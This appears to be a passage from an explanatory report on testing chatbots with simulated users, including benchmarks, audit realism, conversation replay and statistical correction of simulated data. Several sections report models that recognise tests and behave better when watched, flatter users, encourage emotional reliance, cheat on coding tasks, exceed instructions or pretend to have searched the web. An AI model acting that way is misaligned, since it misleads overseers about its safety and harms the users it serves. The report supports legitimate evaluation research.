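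The role-players who behaved most like impatient users may be missing from the data. Bean and colleagues excluded 101 people who were assigned to a group but left partway through the trial. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* used GPT-5 to check whether each crowdworker had played the part with reasonable effort, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had judged acceptable. Simulators might look even more unrealistic when compared with customers who are free to make little effort or leave.

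Role-playing by human participants could also exaggerate the difference between simulators and real users. A crowdworker may be vague about an order because it is imaginary, while a real customer can open the confirmation email. Real patients also have more information than a written case provides. So although the simulated patients' success rate of 60.7% overestimates that of Bean and colleagues' participants, nobody knows how far it is from the rate for people who are ill.

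Chat logs and sales records don't rely on assigned roles, but they have gaps too. Liu and colleagues' logs may not represent how people use chatbots now. The study also included only conversations in which the user stayed with one task for at least four turns, which leaves out people who quit after one bad answer. Chen had verified payments, but only from one company's customers. A company with its own logs could include short conversations and check whether simulated users abandon the chatbot as often as its customers do. To find out whether simulated users follow the chatbot's advice as often as customers do, the company would also have to ask customers what they did afterwards.

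## Using simulated users to test for harmful behaviour

Liu and colleagues found simulated users easier to deal with than real ones, so developers looking for harmful behaviour tell simulated users to be difficult. The simulated user may insist on a false claim, describe a crisis or ask for affection, and another model then scores the chatbot's replies. Some harmful replies look kind. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) cites "you are definitely fine", which a frightened person may take as a medical opinion, and "I'll always be here", which can sound like a promise.

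In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten chatbots by having Claude Sonnet 5 play teenagers and adults in 4,854 scenarios with each chatbot. Every scenario gave Claude a persona, a reason for seeking help, a hidden aim of making the chatbot fail, and moves to make at particular turns, such as contesting the chatbot's last reply. After at most six turns, a judge model decided whether the chatbot had shown one specified behaviour. The chatbots showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the conversations testing for them, and avoided the harmful behaviours in 53.1% of those testing for them.

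### Whether a model can fail and how often it does

In one ImpactBench conversation, the simulated user played someone who felt unheard because their sister gave unwanted advice when they complained about work. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user kept asking how it compared with the sister, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

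A real person could easily have sent the same messages, so by Mook's argument the conversation shows that the model can talk this way, whether or not the simulated user was typical.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their scenarios as stress tests and warn against reading the failure rates as estimates for ordinary use, so the 53.1% figure doesn't show that chatbots behave harmfully in nearly half of real conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* gives a similar warning about its tests of emotional reliance and mental health, which the company built around cases its models were handling badly. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 at 92% and the previous version at 27%. The update did much better on these hard cases, but the earlier version did not necessarily fail 73% of distressed users.

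To estimate how often a chatbot behaves harmfully in real use, a developer needs to know how often users create the situation being tested and weight the test results by that frequency. Suppose a chatbot claims to understand users better than their families do in 40% of conversations where users press it to, and in 0.1% of others. If 1 in 200 real conversations includes such pressure, the overall rate is about 0.3%. If 1 in 20 does, the rate is about 2.1%. The test can estimate only the 40% figure, and only if simulated users apply pressure much as real users do.

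Rankings can also depend on the mix of situations tested. On avoiding harm, GPT-5.6 Luna came second among the ten chatbots when every ImpactBench conversation counted equally, but fourth when every component benchmark counted equally. Neither weighting reflects how often real users get into these situations. The same problem affects Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits. In Petri, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the target model's surroundings. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the scores as meaningful mainly in relative terms, because their absolute size depends on how many scenarios could provoke each behaviour.

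### How simulated users respond to disagreement

A test with several turns also depends on how the simulated user reacts to the chatbot. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied what happens after a chatbot disagrees with someone. From WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Huang selected replies in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated as their own. Simulators then read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real one.

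A judge model labelled a message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the chatbot had said, or insisted on their own position. The main comparison used 1,777 conversations in which both the real user and the main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, had replied. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time after both. Huang's measure of the gap in sensitivity is the simulator's difference minus the real users' difference:

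$$D=(0.271-0.271)-(0.205-0.082)\approx-0.12$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to −0.08. Because $D$ measures an effect, pushing back too often by the same amount in both situations would not change it. Other simulators came closer to real users on this measure:

| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 |
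| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 |

Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations, in which real users' rates were about 21% and 9%. Sonnet and Opus responded to disagreement roughly as much as people did, but they pushed back far too often overall to accurately predict how much pressure a chatbot will face.

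Luna seems to have reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. It pushed back against 21.1% of the chatbot's challenges that another model judged correct and 48.8% of those judged incorrect. For real users, the figures were 19.3% and 23.8%. When the chatbot agreed with a claim judged to be false, real users pushed back 12.2% of the time and Luna 58.1%, often disputing the position it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it was wrong.

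Huang tried two fixes. Showing Luna real users' messages from similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but didn't do the same for its sensitivity to disagreement. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, restored the difference between its responses to challenges and to endorsements. But this prompt included the behaviour Huang was measuring, so Luna may just have followed the instruction. Luna still disputed about half of the challenges judged incorrect.

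### What this means for tests of flattery

In a common test of flattery, a simulated user disagrees with the chatbot to see whether it backs down. Backing down is a fault only if the chatbot was right. Suppose a chatbot challenges 100 users and is right 80 times. At Luna's rates, about 27 users would push back, and the chatbot would have been wrong in 37% of those cases. At real users' rates, about 20 would push back, and it would have been wrong in 24%. A test that counted every instance of backing down as flattery would be misleading with either set of users, but more so with Luna.

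The effect could be more serious for a chatbot that agrees with false claims. Luna often corrects the claim, which gives the chatbot an easy chance to recover. Real users usually carry on without correcting it, and the chatbot may flatter them again. A developer who scored only the end of each conversation with Luna could therefore miss much of the flattery that real users would experience.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by telling the simulator exactly when to insist on a false claim, then checking that it did. This is a good way to find out whether a chatbot can hold its position. But because the developer decides how often the simulated users apply pressure, the test can't measure how often flattery occurs after release.

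The size of Luna's error is uncertain because Huang did not randomly assign challenges and endorsements, and the two sets of conversations differed in topic, length and date. In the largest batch of conversations selected the same way, $D$ was −0.08. The challenges were also unusually explicit. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only about 8% to 10% of real users pushed back.

The labels add more uncertainty because models produced them. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the simulators, and nobody labelled the messages by hand using Huang's definitions. One alternative judge gave a $D$ of +0.02 on 100 conversations. $D$ also depends on what counts as pushback. Luna responded to 21.2% of challenges by claiming that the chatbot had misunderstood its request, compared with 5.7% for real users. If a third to a half of such messages were really disguised insistence, $D$ would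 be between −0.08 and −0.05. If all of them were, it would be +0.03. Huang's study therefore gives stronger support for testing each simulator's reactions than for the estimate that Luna's error is exactly 12 points.

### How test makers check realism

ImpactBench chose its simulator by having five internal experts rate six candidate models on ten scenarios without knowing which model was which. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest for realism. This kind of check can identify the candidate that raters find most convincing, but that candidate could still be unrealistic.

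Archiwaranguprok and colleagues later made broader checks. Ten internal experts rated 86 conversations. They found the user somewhat or very realistic in 81% and judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot in 71%. A panel of 19 outside experts assessed whether sample conversations properly tested the behaviours in question. Of their 33 assessments, 20 were favourable, 10 unsure and 3 unfavourable.

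Such reviews can catch contrived messages and badly designed scenarios, but they are less useful for finding errors in how often simulated users do something. A person who reads one conversation in which a user changes their mind about black holes will probably find it plausible. To find out whether simulated users change their minds as often as real users do, researchers have to compare many simulated conversations with real ones.

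*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that counts 14 human-like behaviours in chatbots, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have had a childhood. Gemini 1.5 Pro played users who wanted friendship, life coaching, career advice or help with planning, and had 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots. All four often validated the user's feelings or opinions, and human-like behaviour was most common in the conversations about friendship and life coaching. The researchers also checked the test against the reactions of people who used a chatbot.

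Crowdworkers who read 290 of the conversations rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the chatbots 3.47. The researchers then recruited 1,101 people and randomly assigned them to talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They instructed one version to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few, and the simulated test confirmed that the two differed. Participants rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25, and were more likely to describe the first in terms that suit a person.

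This is good evidence that the behaviours counted in the test affect how people see a chatbot, which the ImpactBench reviews could not establish for their measures. But the experiment compared two versions designed to be very different, so it doesn't show that the test can distinguish between chatbots with similar scores. It also doesn't show that chatbots behave the same way with people as with the simulated user. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried other models and personas as the user, the four broad categories of behaviour stayed in the same order, but their frequencies changed. To check the frequencies, researchers would need to count the behaviours in real people's conversations with the same chatbots, as Bean and colleagues did with correct diagnoses.

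### When the model recognises a test

An unrealistic user can also change how the chatbot behaves. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They may then behave better, so the test makes them look safer than they are. The opposite error is also possible, since Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule out that some of the bad behaviour they found was a performance by models that had recognised the test.

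Developers have paid increasing attention to this problem. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on measuring awareness of being tested that the model does not put into words. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real ChatGPT conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each kind of test as tests, and 5.38% of the real ones. Many of the tests were coding tasks or exam questions with an obvious format, so the figures may not apply to tests with a good simulated user. GPT-5.2 also reasoned explicitly about being evaluated much less often when it was not asked, between 1.2% and 26.8% of the time in tests of alignment.

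Anthropic distinguishes between necessary and avoidable clues that a model is being tested. A test of whether a model abuses its authority has to give it some authority, even if that looks unusual, but the test can avoid implausible user behaviour. Anthropic filtered out implausible messages and rewrote scenarios, which reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47%. But some models then overlooked the opportunities to misbehave because these had become less obvious, so a lower rate of misbehaviour did not necessarily mean that a model had noticed the opportunities and declined them.

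Making individual messages more natural may not be enough to make an audit realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* attributes the remaining lack of realism to the harmful scenarios themselves and to the unnatural way the conversations develop.

More realistic tests can reveal different faults. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Petri's auditor revise each turn using feedback from a copy of the model under test. The revisions raised the share of comparisons in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated an audit as more realistic than a real conversation from 10% to 26%, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable to the model. Concerning behaviour increased in Sonnet and two other models but decreased in GPT-5.5. In the revised audits, two Claude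 models tended to give in to a sympathetic user who pushed back just once.

A developer using only the original audits could have missed that weakness. But the revised audits were also longer, more gradual and less faithful to their instructions, so these changes, rather than the models' failure to recognise a test, may have caused the new behaviour.

Making audits more realistic doesn't always change their results. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. The audits then won 32.8% of realism comparisons with real conversations, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly. Small differences in win rate mean little, because *Measuring eval awareness* reports that judges tend to favour whichever conversation they see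 second.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can replay real conversations instead of inventing a user. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using a tool. Because the conversations were a random sample, the share of bad replies was a direct prediction of the rate after release. Replayed conversations looked like tests about as often as real ones did.

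The researchers compared predictions with actual rates for three releases. When a rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, while tests built from difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, only 11 of the 20 behaviours were predicted better by replay than by assuming no change. Replay did better where rates had changed more, giving the more accurate prediction in 8 of 11 comparisons.

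The largest error was in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. Outside researchers can replay WildChat conversations instead, but these are older. Predictions based on them were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent data.

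The main limitation for tests of distress or attachment is that the recorded user can't react to a new reply. Suppose a lonely person complains about their friends, and the new chatbot tells the person they don't need anyone else. The person might object or might come to rely on the chatbot, but their recorded next message doesn't show which, because they wrote it in response to a different reply.

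The earlier part of the conversation also reflects the old chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found that once a chatbot had shown one human-like behaviour, it was more likely to show others in its next reply. If a new chatbot is warmer than the old one, replay leaves out the warmth the new one would already have shown, and may underestimate how attached users become. In the GPT-5.4 study, using conversations from an older model made predictions wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5, and preliminary attempts to simulate further turns didn't noticeably improve them. But those results come from similar models and from graders that looked at one reply at a time.

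Replay can also miss relevant conversations. The OpenAI study excluded Temporary Chats and users who had not allowed the company to use their data, and people may be especially likely to choose these options when discussing something painful. Like a trial, a sample of conversations can also miss rare harms.

### Continuing real conversations with a simulated user

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) combined the two methods. They took 100 real sessions between people and a coding agent, cut each at a suitable point, and had a model continue as the user for up to three exchanges. The simulated user steered the session towards a situation in which the agent might exceed its instructions. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, and the researchers watched for unrequested changes.

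A judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals. In comparisons with other real sessions, the originals won 43% of the time, the continuations 42%, and audits invented from scratch 29%. In 900 continued sessions, no agent said it was being tested, and only five showed signs of suspicion.

The method still can't show how often harmful behaviour occurs in real use, because the researchers choose the scenarios. The seeded behaviours appeared in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending mainly on the scenario. The evidence is also from coding tasks, where users may be easier to imitate than someone in distress.

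In a continued conversation, the simulated user can respond to the new chatbot, but its responses may be wrong in the way Luna's were. A developer with suitable records can check for this before the test by giving the simulator the original conversation, up to and including the old chatbot's reply, and comparing its next message with what the person actually wrote. For a test of attachment, the comparison should include conversations where the old chatbot encouraged the user to rely on it and others where it suggested talking to a friend. If real users reacted differently to the two kinds of reply and the simulator did not, its later messages would be poor evidence of how attachment develops.

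## Combining human and simulated data

A simulator with known errors can still save researchers time or money if they combine its answers with answers from people. Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies, which differ mainly in what they use the human data for.

### Three strategies

Many researchers first show that a model matches people in some studies, then use the model alone in related ones. For example, a company might find that simulated users reproduced the effects of five old chatbot warnings, and so test a sixth only on simulated users. Researchers have accepted several kinds of evidence for a match, including effects in the same direction, correlated effect sizes, and judges being unable to tell simulated answers from real ones.

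Other researchers simulate first and validate afterwards, like the company that simulated 30 warnings and tested the most promising ones on people. The conclusion then rests on the human results, so a bad simulation wastes effort but doesn't put a false number in the paper. The waste could be large, because many effects in social science are small and a slight bias in the simulator can hide or reverse them. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Manning and colleagues that simulated situations such as bargaining over a mug. The simulation predicted the correct sign for 10 of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller effects.

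The third strategy is statistical correction, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. Researchers put the same questions to people and to the simulator, measure the simulator's error, and remove it from a larger set of simulated answers. Of the three strategies, only this one uses simulated answers in the final estimate and still gives a valid confidence interval.

### Why a good match does not justify replacing people

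Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out two conditions that must hold before researchers can safely simply substitute a model's output for a human measurement. They focus mainly on economists who use models to label texts, but treat simulated participants as a case of the same problem.

One condition is no leakage, meaning that the material used to test the model, such as the five old warnings, was not in its training data. To show how common leakage can be, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress. It completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore anything it had learned after each bill's introduction, it still completed 330.

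Researchers can prevent leakage by writing new warnings after the model's weights are public. Alternatively, they can define the whole set of cases in advance. A company could list 300 combinations of warning and question, choose 40 at random, and test those on people. The simulator's average accuracy on the 40 is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 300, even if it had memorised some of them. The estimate doesn't apply to warnings that aren't on the list.

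The other condition is that the model's errors leave the quantity of interest unchanged. Realistic answers don't ensure this, as Li and Ji's climate simulations showed. For example, if the true checking rates are 40% without a warning and 50% with one, a simulator that predicts 90% of individuals correctly could still produce rates of 30% and 60% if its errors run in opposite directions in the two groups. The warning's effect would then appear to be 30 percentage points instead of 10.

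This example is extreme, but milder errors also cause serious problems. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Adding more simulated answers would lower that percentage further, because the intervals would narrow around the biased estimate.

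A researcher also has many simulators to choose from. Ludwig and colleagues had five GPT models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts each, and estimated how the labels related to share prices. Changing the model or prompt could change both the size and the direction of the estimated relationship. Without human labels, a researcher can't tell from the data which version is right, and could keep trying prompts until one gave the desired result.

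Researchers would need to know how people respond to a new warning before they could be confident that a simulator meets the second condition for it, and by then they wouldn't need the simulator.

### Correcting a simulated average

Correction avoids this problem by using some human data from the study itself. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

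Suppose a company has profiles of 10,200 people and wants to know how many would check a chatbot's advice. It asks 200 of them, chosen at random, and 40% say they would. It also simulates everyone's answers. In the simulation, 55% of the 200 people it asked and 52% of the other 10,000 say they would.

On the 200 people, the simulator is 15 points too high. If it is about equally wrong for the other 10,000, their true rate is

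$$0.52-(0.55-0.40)=0.37$$

The same sum can start from the human figure:

$$0.40-(0.55-0.52)=0.37$$

In this form, the correction uses the simulator only to judge whether the 200 people are typical. Their simulated rate is higher than that of the other 10,000, which suggests that they happen to be slightly more inclined to check than is typical, so the correction lowers the estimate.

How far it should come down depends on how good the simulator is at telling people apart. The general formula includes a weight, $\lambda$:

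$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_n-\lambda\,(\bar f_n-\bar f_N)$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the average human answer from $n$ people, $\bar f_n$ is the average simulated answer for the same people, and $\bar f_N$ is the average simulated answer for $N$ others. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator (*PPI++*, 2023). Since both groups come from the same population, the bracketed term averages zero over repeated samples, however biased the simulator is. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) uses this to show that the estimate of an average is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$.

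The best $\lambda$ is the one that makes the estimate most precise. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across people, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}-\frac{2\lambda\rho\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n}+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right)$$

This is smallest when

$$\lambda=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_f}\times\frac{N}{n+N}$$

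With yes-or-no answers and a correlation of 0.3, $\lambda$ is about 0.29 in the example, and the corrected rate is

$$0.40-0.29\times0.03\approx0.39$$

Using a $\lambda$ of 1 with such a weak simulator would be worse than ignoring the simulator. The estimate from the 200 people and the simulator would still be unbiased, but only about as precise as an estimate from 138 people alone.

### How much the simulated answers add

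Putting the best $\lambda$ into the variance formula shows how many people the researchers would have needed to get the same precision without a simulator:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\dfrac{N}{n+N}}$$

For the 200 people and 10,000 simulated answers in the example, this gives:

| Correlation between human and simulated answers | Effective number of people | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
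| 0 (simulator useless) | 200 | 6.8 points |
| 0.2 | 208 | 6.7 points |
| 0.3 | 219 | 6.5 points |
| 0.5 | 265 | 5.9 points |
| 0.8 | 537 | 4.1 points |

Generating more simulated answers would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number would raise the effective sample only from 219 to 220. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a simulator that explains half of the variation in people's answers roughly halves the number of people needed. This rule of thumb is less reliable with fewer than 20 people. A formula in *Sim2Val* (2025) gives the exact reduction. To match the precision of 200 people without a simulator, the company would need about 182 people at a correlation of 0.3 and 73 at 0.8.

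Gains in practice have been close to the bottom of this range. Hullman and colleagues report that David Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. This raised the effective sample from 10,000 to at most 11,275, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 by the formula above. Krsteski and colleagues tried the method on two large surveys, using 100 human responses, and gained up to 14%. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the people they copied.

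Better simulators would help, but people's inconsistency limits how much. Suppose people answer the same question twice, a week apart, and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.5. A simulator that predicted everyone's stable tendency exactly would still correlate at only $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$ with their answers on a given day. The 200 people would then count as about 392, and no simulator that predicts only stable tendencies could do better.

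Correction works better when the human measurement is more consistent. Ludwig and colleagues tested correction on congressional bills whose topics trained people had already labelled. They repeatedly took 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250 of them to correct a model's labels for the rest. The corrected estimates were reliably unbiased and on average more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. In *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), Hullman warns against expecting similar gains from simulated participants, because survey answers tend to be noisier than labels. A safety team may therefore gain more from correcting a model that labels transcripts as harmful or harmless than from correcting simulated users.

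Whether a small gain is worthwhile depends on who the participants are. At the £2.25 each that Bean and colleagues paid, 19 extra crowdworkers would cost about £43, less than the cost of an hour of many researchers' time, while the same number of physicians could cost thousands of pounds. But a study of physicians may include only 30 people, and at a correlation of 0.3 the simulator would add the equivalent of about three more.

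### Correcting an effect

To estimate the effect of a warning, researchers can correct the average in each condition and subtract one from the other. Suppose the 200 people in the example saw no warning, while another 200 saw one and 50% of them said they would check. With the warning, the simulated rate is 70% for the second 200 people and 69% for the 10,000 others.

The estimated effect is 17 points ($0.69-0.52$) from the simulator alone and 10 points from the human data alone. With a correlation of 0.3 in both conditions, the corrected estimate is about 10.5 points, and the margin of error falls from 9.7 points to 9.3. Correction keeps the simulator's exaggeration out of the result but does little to make up for a small human sample.

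van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, develop several estimators of this kind for randomised experiments. Some choose $\lambda$ separately for each condition, which makes sense if a simulator is better at predicting people who haven't seen a warning. Their estimators are unbiased even in small samples under stated design conditions, and their software helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and simulated answers.

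For the correction to work, the people in the human sample and those in the larger set must come from the same population. Otherwise, the bracket in the formula no longer averages zero. Researchers who survey 200 crowdworkers and then invent 10,000 personas to match the census break this rule. Researchers must also avoid training the simulator on the human answers they use for the correction, or adjusting its prompt to fit those answers, because the simulator's error would then be smaller for the 200 people than for everyone else.

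### Whose behaviour the corrected figure describes

A corrected estimate describes the population that the human sample came from. If the 200 people were crowdworkers, the method estimates the share of crowdworkers who would check, and 10,000 simulated answers make that estimate slightly more precise. If 37% of crowdworkers check but only 25% of the chatbot's users do, the estimate will approach 37% as the human sample grows. Calling the simulated participants "users" in their prompts doesn't change this.

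In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) developed a method for cases where the human sample differs from the target population, with ratings of chatbot replies in mind. For example, a company might have ratings from crowdworkers but want to know how its own users, who are older, would rate the same chatbot.

In this method, researchers first train a statistical model on the crowdworkers to predict a person's rating from their traits, the content they rated, and the rating an LLM gave when prompted to act as someone with those traits. They average the model's predictions over the target population, then correct that average using the model's errors on the crowdworkers. To do this, they give more weight to crowdworkers who resemble the target population and add the weighted average error to the average prediction. The weights also adjust for people who dropped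 out or failed attention checks.

For example, suppose that novices make up 75% of the crowdworkers and 25% of the chatbot's users, and the rest are daily users. The statistical model predicts that 30% of novices and 50% of daily users check advice, so the prediction for the chatbot's users is

$$0.25\times30+0.75\times50=45\%$$

Among the crowdworkers, 34% of novices and 46% of daily users actually check. The prediction was therefore 4 points too low for novices and 4 points too high for daily users. Weighted to match the chatbot's users, the average error is

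$$0.25\times4+0.75\times(-4)=-2$$

The final estimate of 43% is correct for this mixture of people because the weights were right, even though the predictions were wrong for both groups. If the predictions had been right, the estimate would have been correct even with wrong weights, because there would have been no error to add. Statisticians call such a method doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

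Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on data in which they had deliberately made the raters and conversations differ from the target. In a test using conversations from the PRISM dataset, with GPT-5 supplying the "human" ratings, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 93% of the time on average. In another, with real human ratings from the DICES dataset, the intervals were too narrow and contained the true average 86% of the time. Intervals from PPI++, which assumes that the two populations are the same, almost never contained it in either test.

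The method assumes that every kind of person and content in the target also appears in the human sample, and that each kind of rater has some chance of finishing the task. It also assumes that people who drop out would have given the same ratings, on average, as people who stay, have the same recorded traits and see the same content.

The assumption most likely to fail in safety research is that people with the same recorded traits respond the same way in both populations. A 45-year-old crowdworker and a 45-year-old in debt may have used the chatbot equally often, but only the person in debt has to live with the consequences of its advice. Neither the predictions nor the weights can account for that difference unless the crowdworkers include people with real debts who ask about their own situations.

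### A plan for one study

Suppose the company wants to know how much a new warning makes users check its chatbot's advice about debt. It first writes down the claim, including the population, comparison and outcome, because these determine what human sample it needs.

The company then uses simulated participants to look for flaws in the draft study. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, built a tool that gives a draft to 50 simulated people and examines the reasoning behind their answers. One survey question asked how often people had encountered content made with AI. A simulated person who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because they might not recognise it, so the answers would reflect people's ability to recognise AI content as well as their exposure to it. Similarly, "Would you check this advice?" could mean phoning a debt counsellor or just asking the chatbot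 again. The simulated answers can be useful without being accurate, because a question with several possible readings needs rewriting. The company can also use this stage to choose among warnings, but not to decide how many people to recruit.

For the human experiment, the company recruits people who already use the chatbot, records traits that might change the warning's effect, and randomly assigns the warning. It should choose a sample size that would be large enough without the simulator. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, it needs about 385 people per condition, so it recruits 400 for each. It also asks some participants the main question again a week later to measure how consistent their answers are.

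Next, the company tests two or three simulators that it chose before seeing the human results. Each simulates the same 800 people, and the company compares the simulated effect with the human effect, separately for novices and daily users. It should not pool the simulators' results, because one that exaggerates the effect could cancel out one that understates it.

To estimate the human ceiling, the company splits its participants into two random halves and estimates the warning's effect in each. With 200 people per condition in each half, the two estimates will differ by more than 7 points about a third of the time by chance, so a simulator that misses one half's effect by 7 points hasn't clearly done worse than a second group of people would have. One experiment of this size is enough to identify a very bad simulator, but the company would have to repeat the comparison over many warnings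 to show that a simulator is good.

The company then calculates the corrected effect, using the simulator and the rule for setting $\lambda$ that it named in advance. Corrected effects from different simulators should differ only by chance, but choosing a simulator afterwards would let the company pick the most favorable result. The company should also compare the average simulated response for its participants with the average for the larger set. In the example with 200 people, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points. A larger gap suggests that the two groups come from different populations, in which case the company should not use the correction.

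None of these steps shows what happens when people use the chatbot for their own debts. The best check is to release the warning to a random half of a small group of users and count how many open a link to a counselling service. The experiment should include the same link so that the results can be compared. If the company can't run such a test, it can at least compare how often participants and users open the link without the warning. If 40% of participants do but only 6% of users do, the warning's effect in percentage points is unlikely to be the same for users, however precisely the experiment measured it.

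The report should give the human, simulated and corrected estimates side by side, each with its margin of error, and describe the human participants. It should also give the correlation, $\lambda$ and the effective sample, along with the simulator's version and prompt, how the company chose both, and how many warnings the company simulated and discarded. Hullman and colleagues point out that if researchers routinely reported their simulated screening next to the human results, others could work out how far to trust simulated rankings in that field.

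Publishing the individual human answers would let other researchers repeat the correction with a better simulator. But a future model might be trained on those answers, which could make it more accurate for these 800 people than for anyone else. The company could publish most of the answers and keep a random portion private for testing later models.
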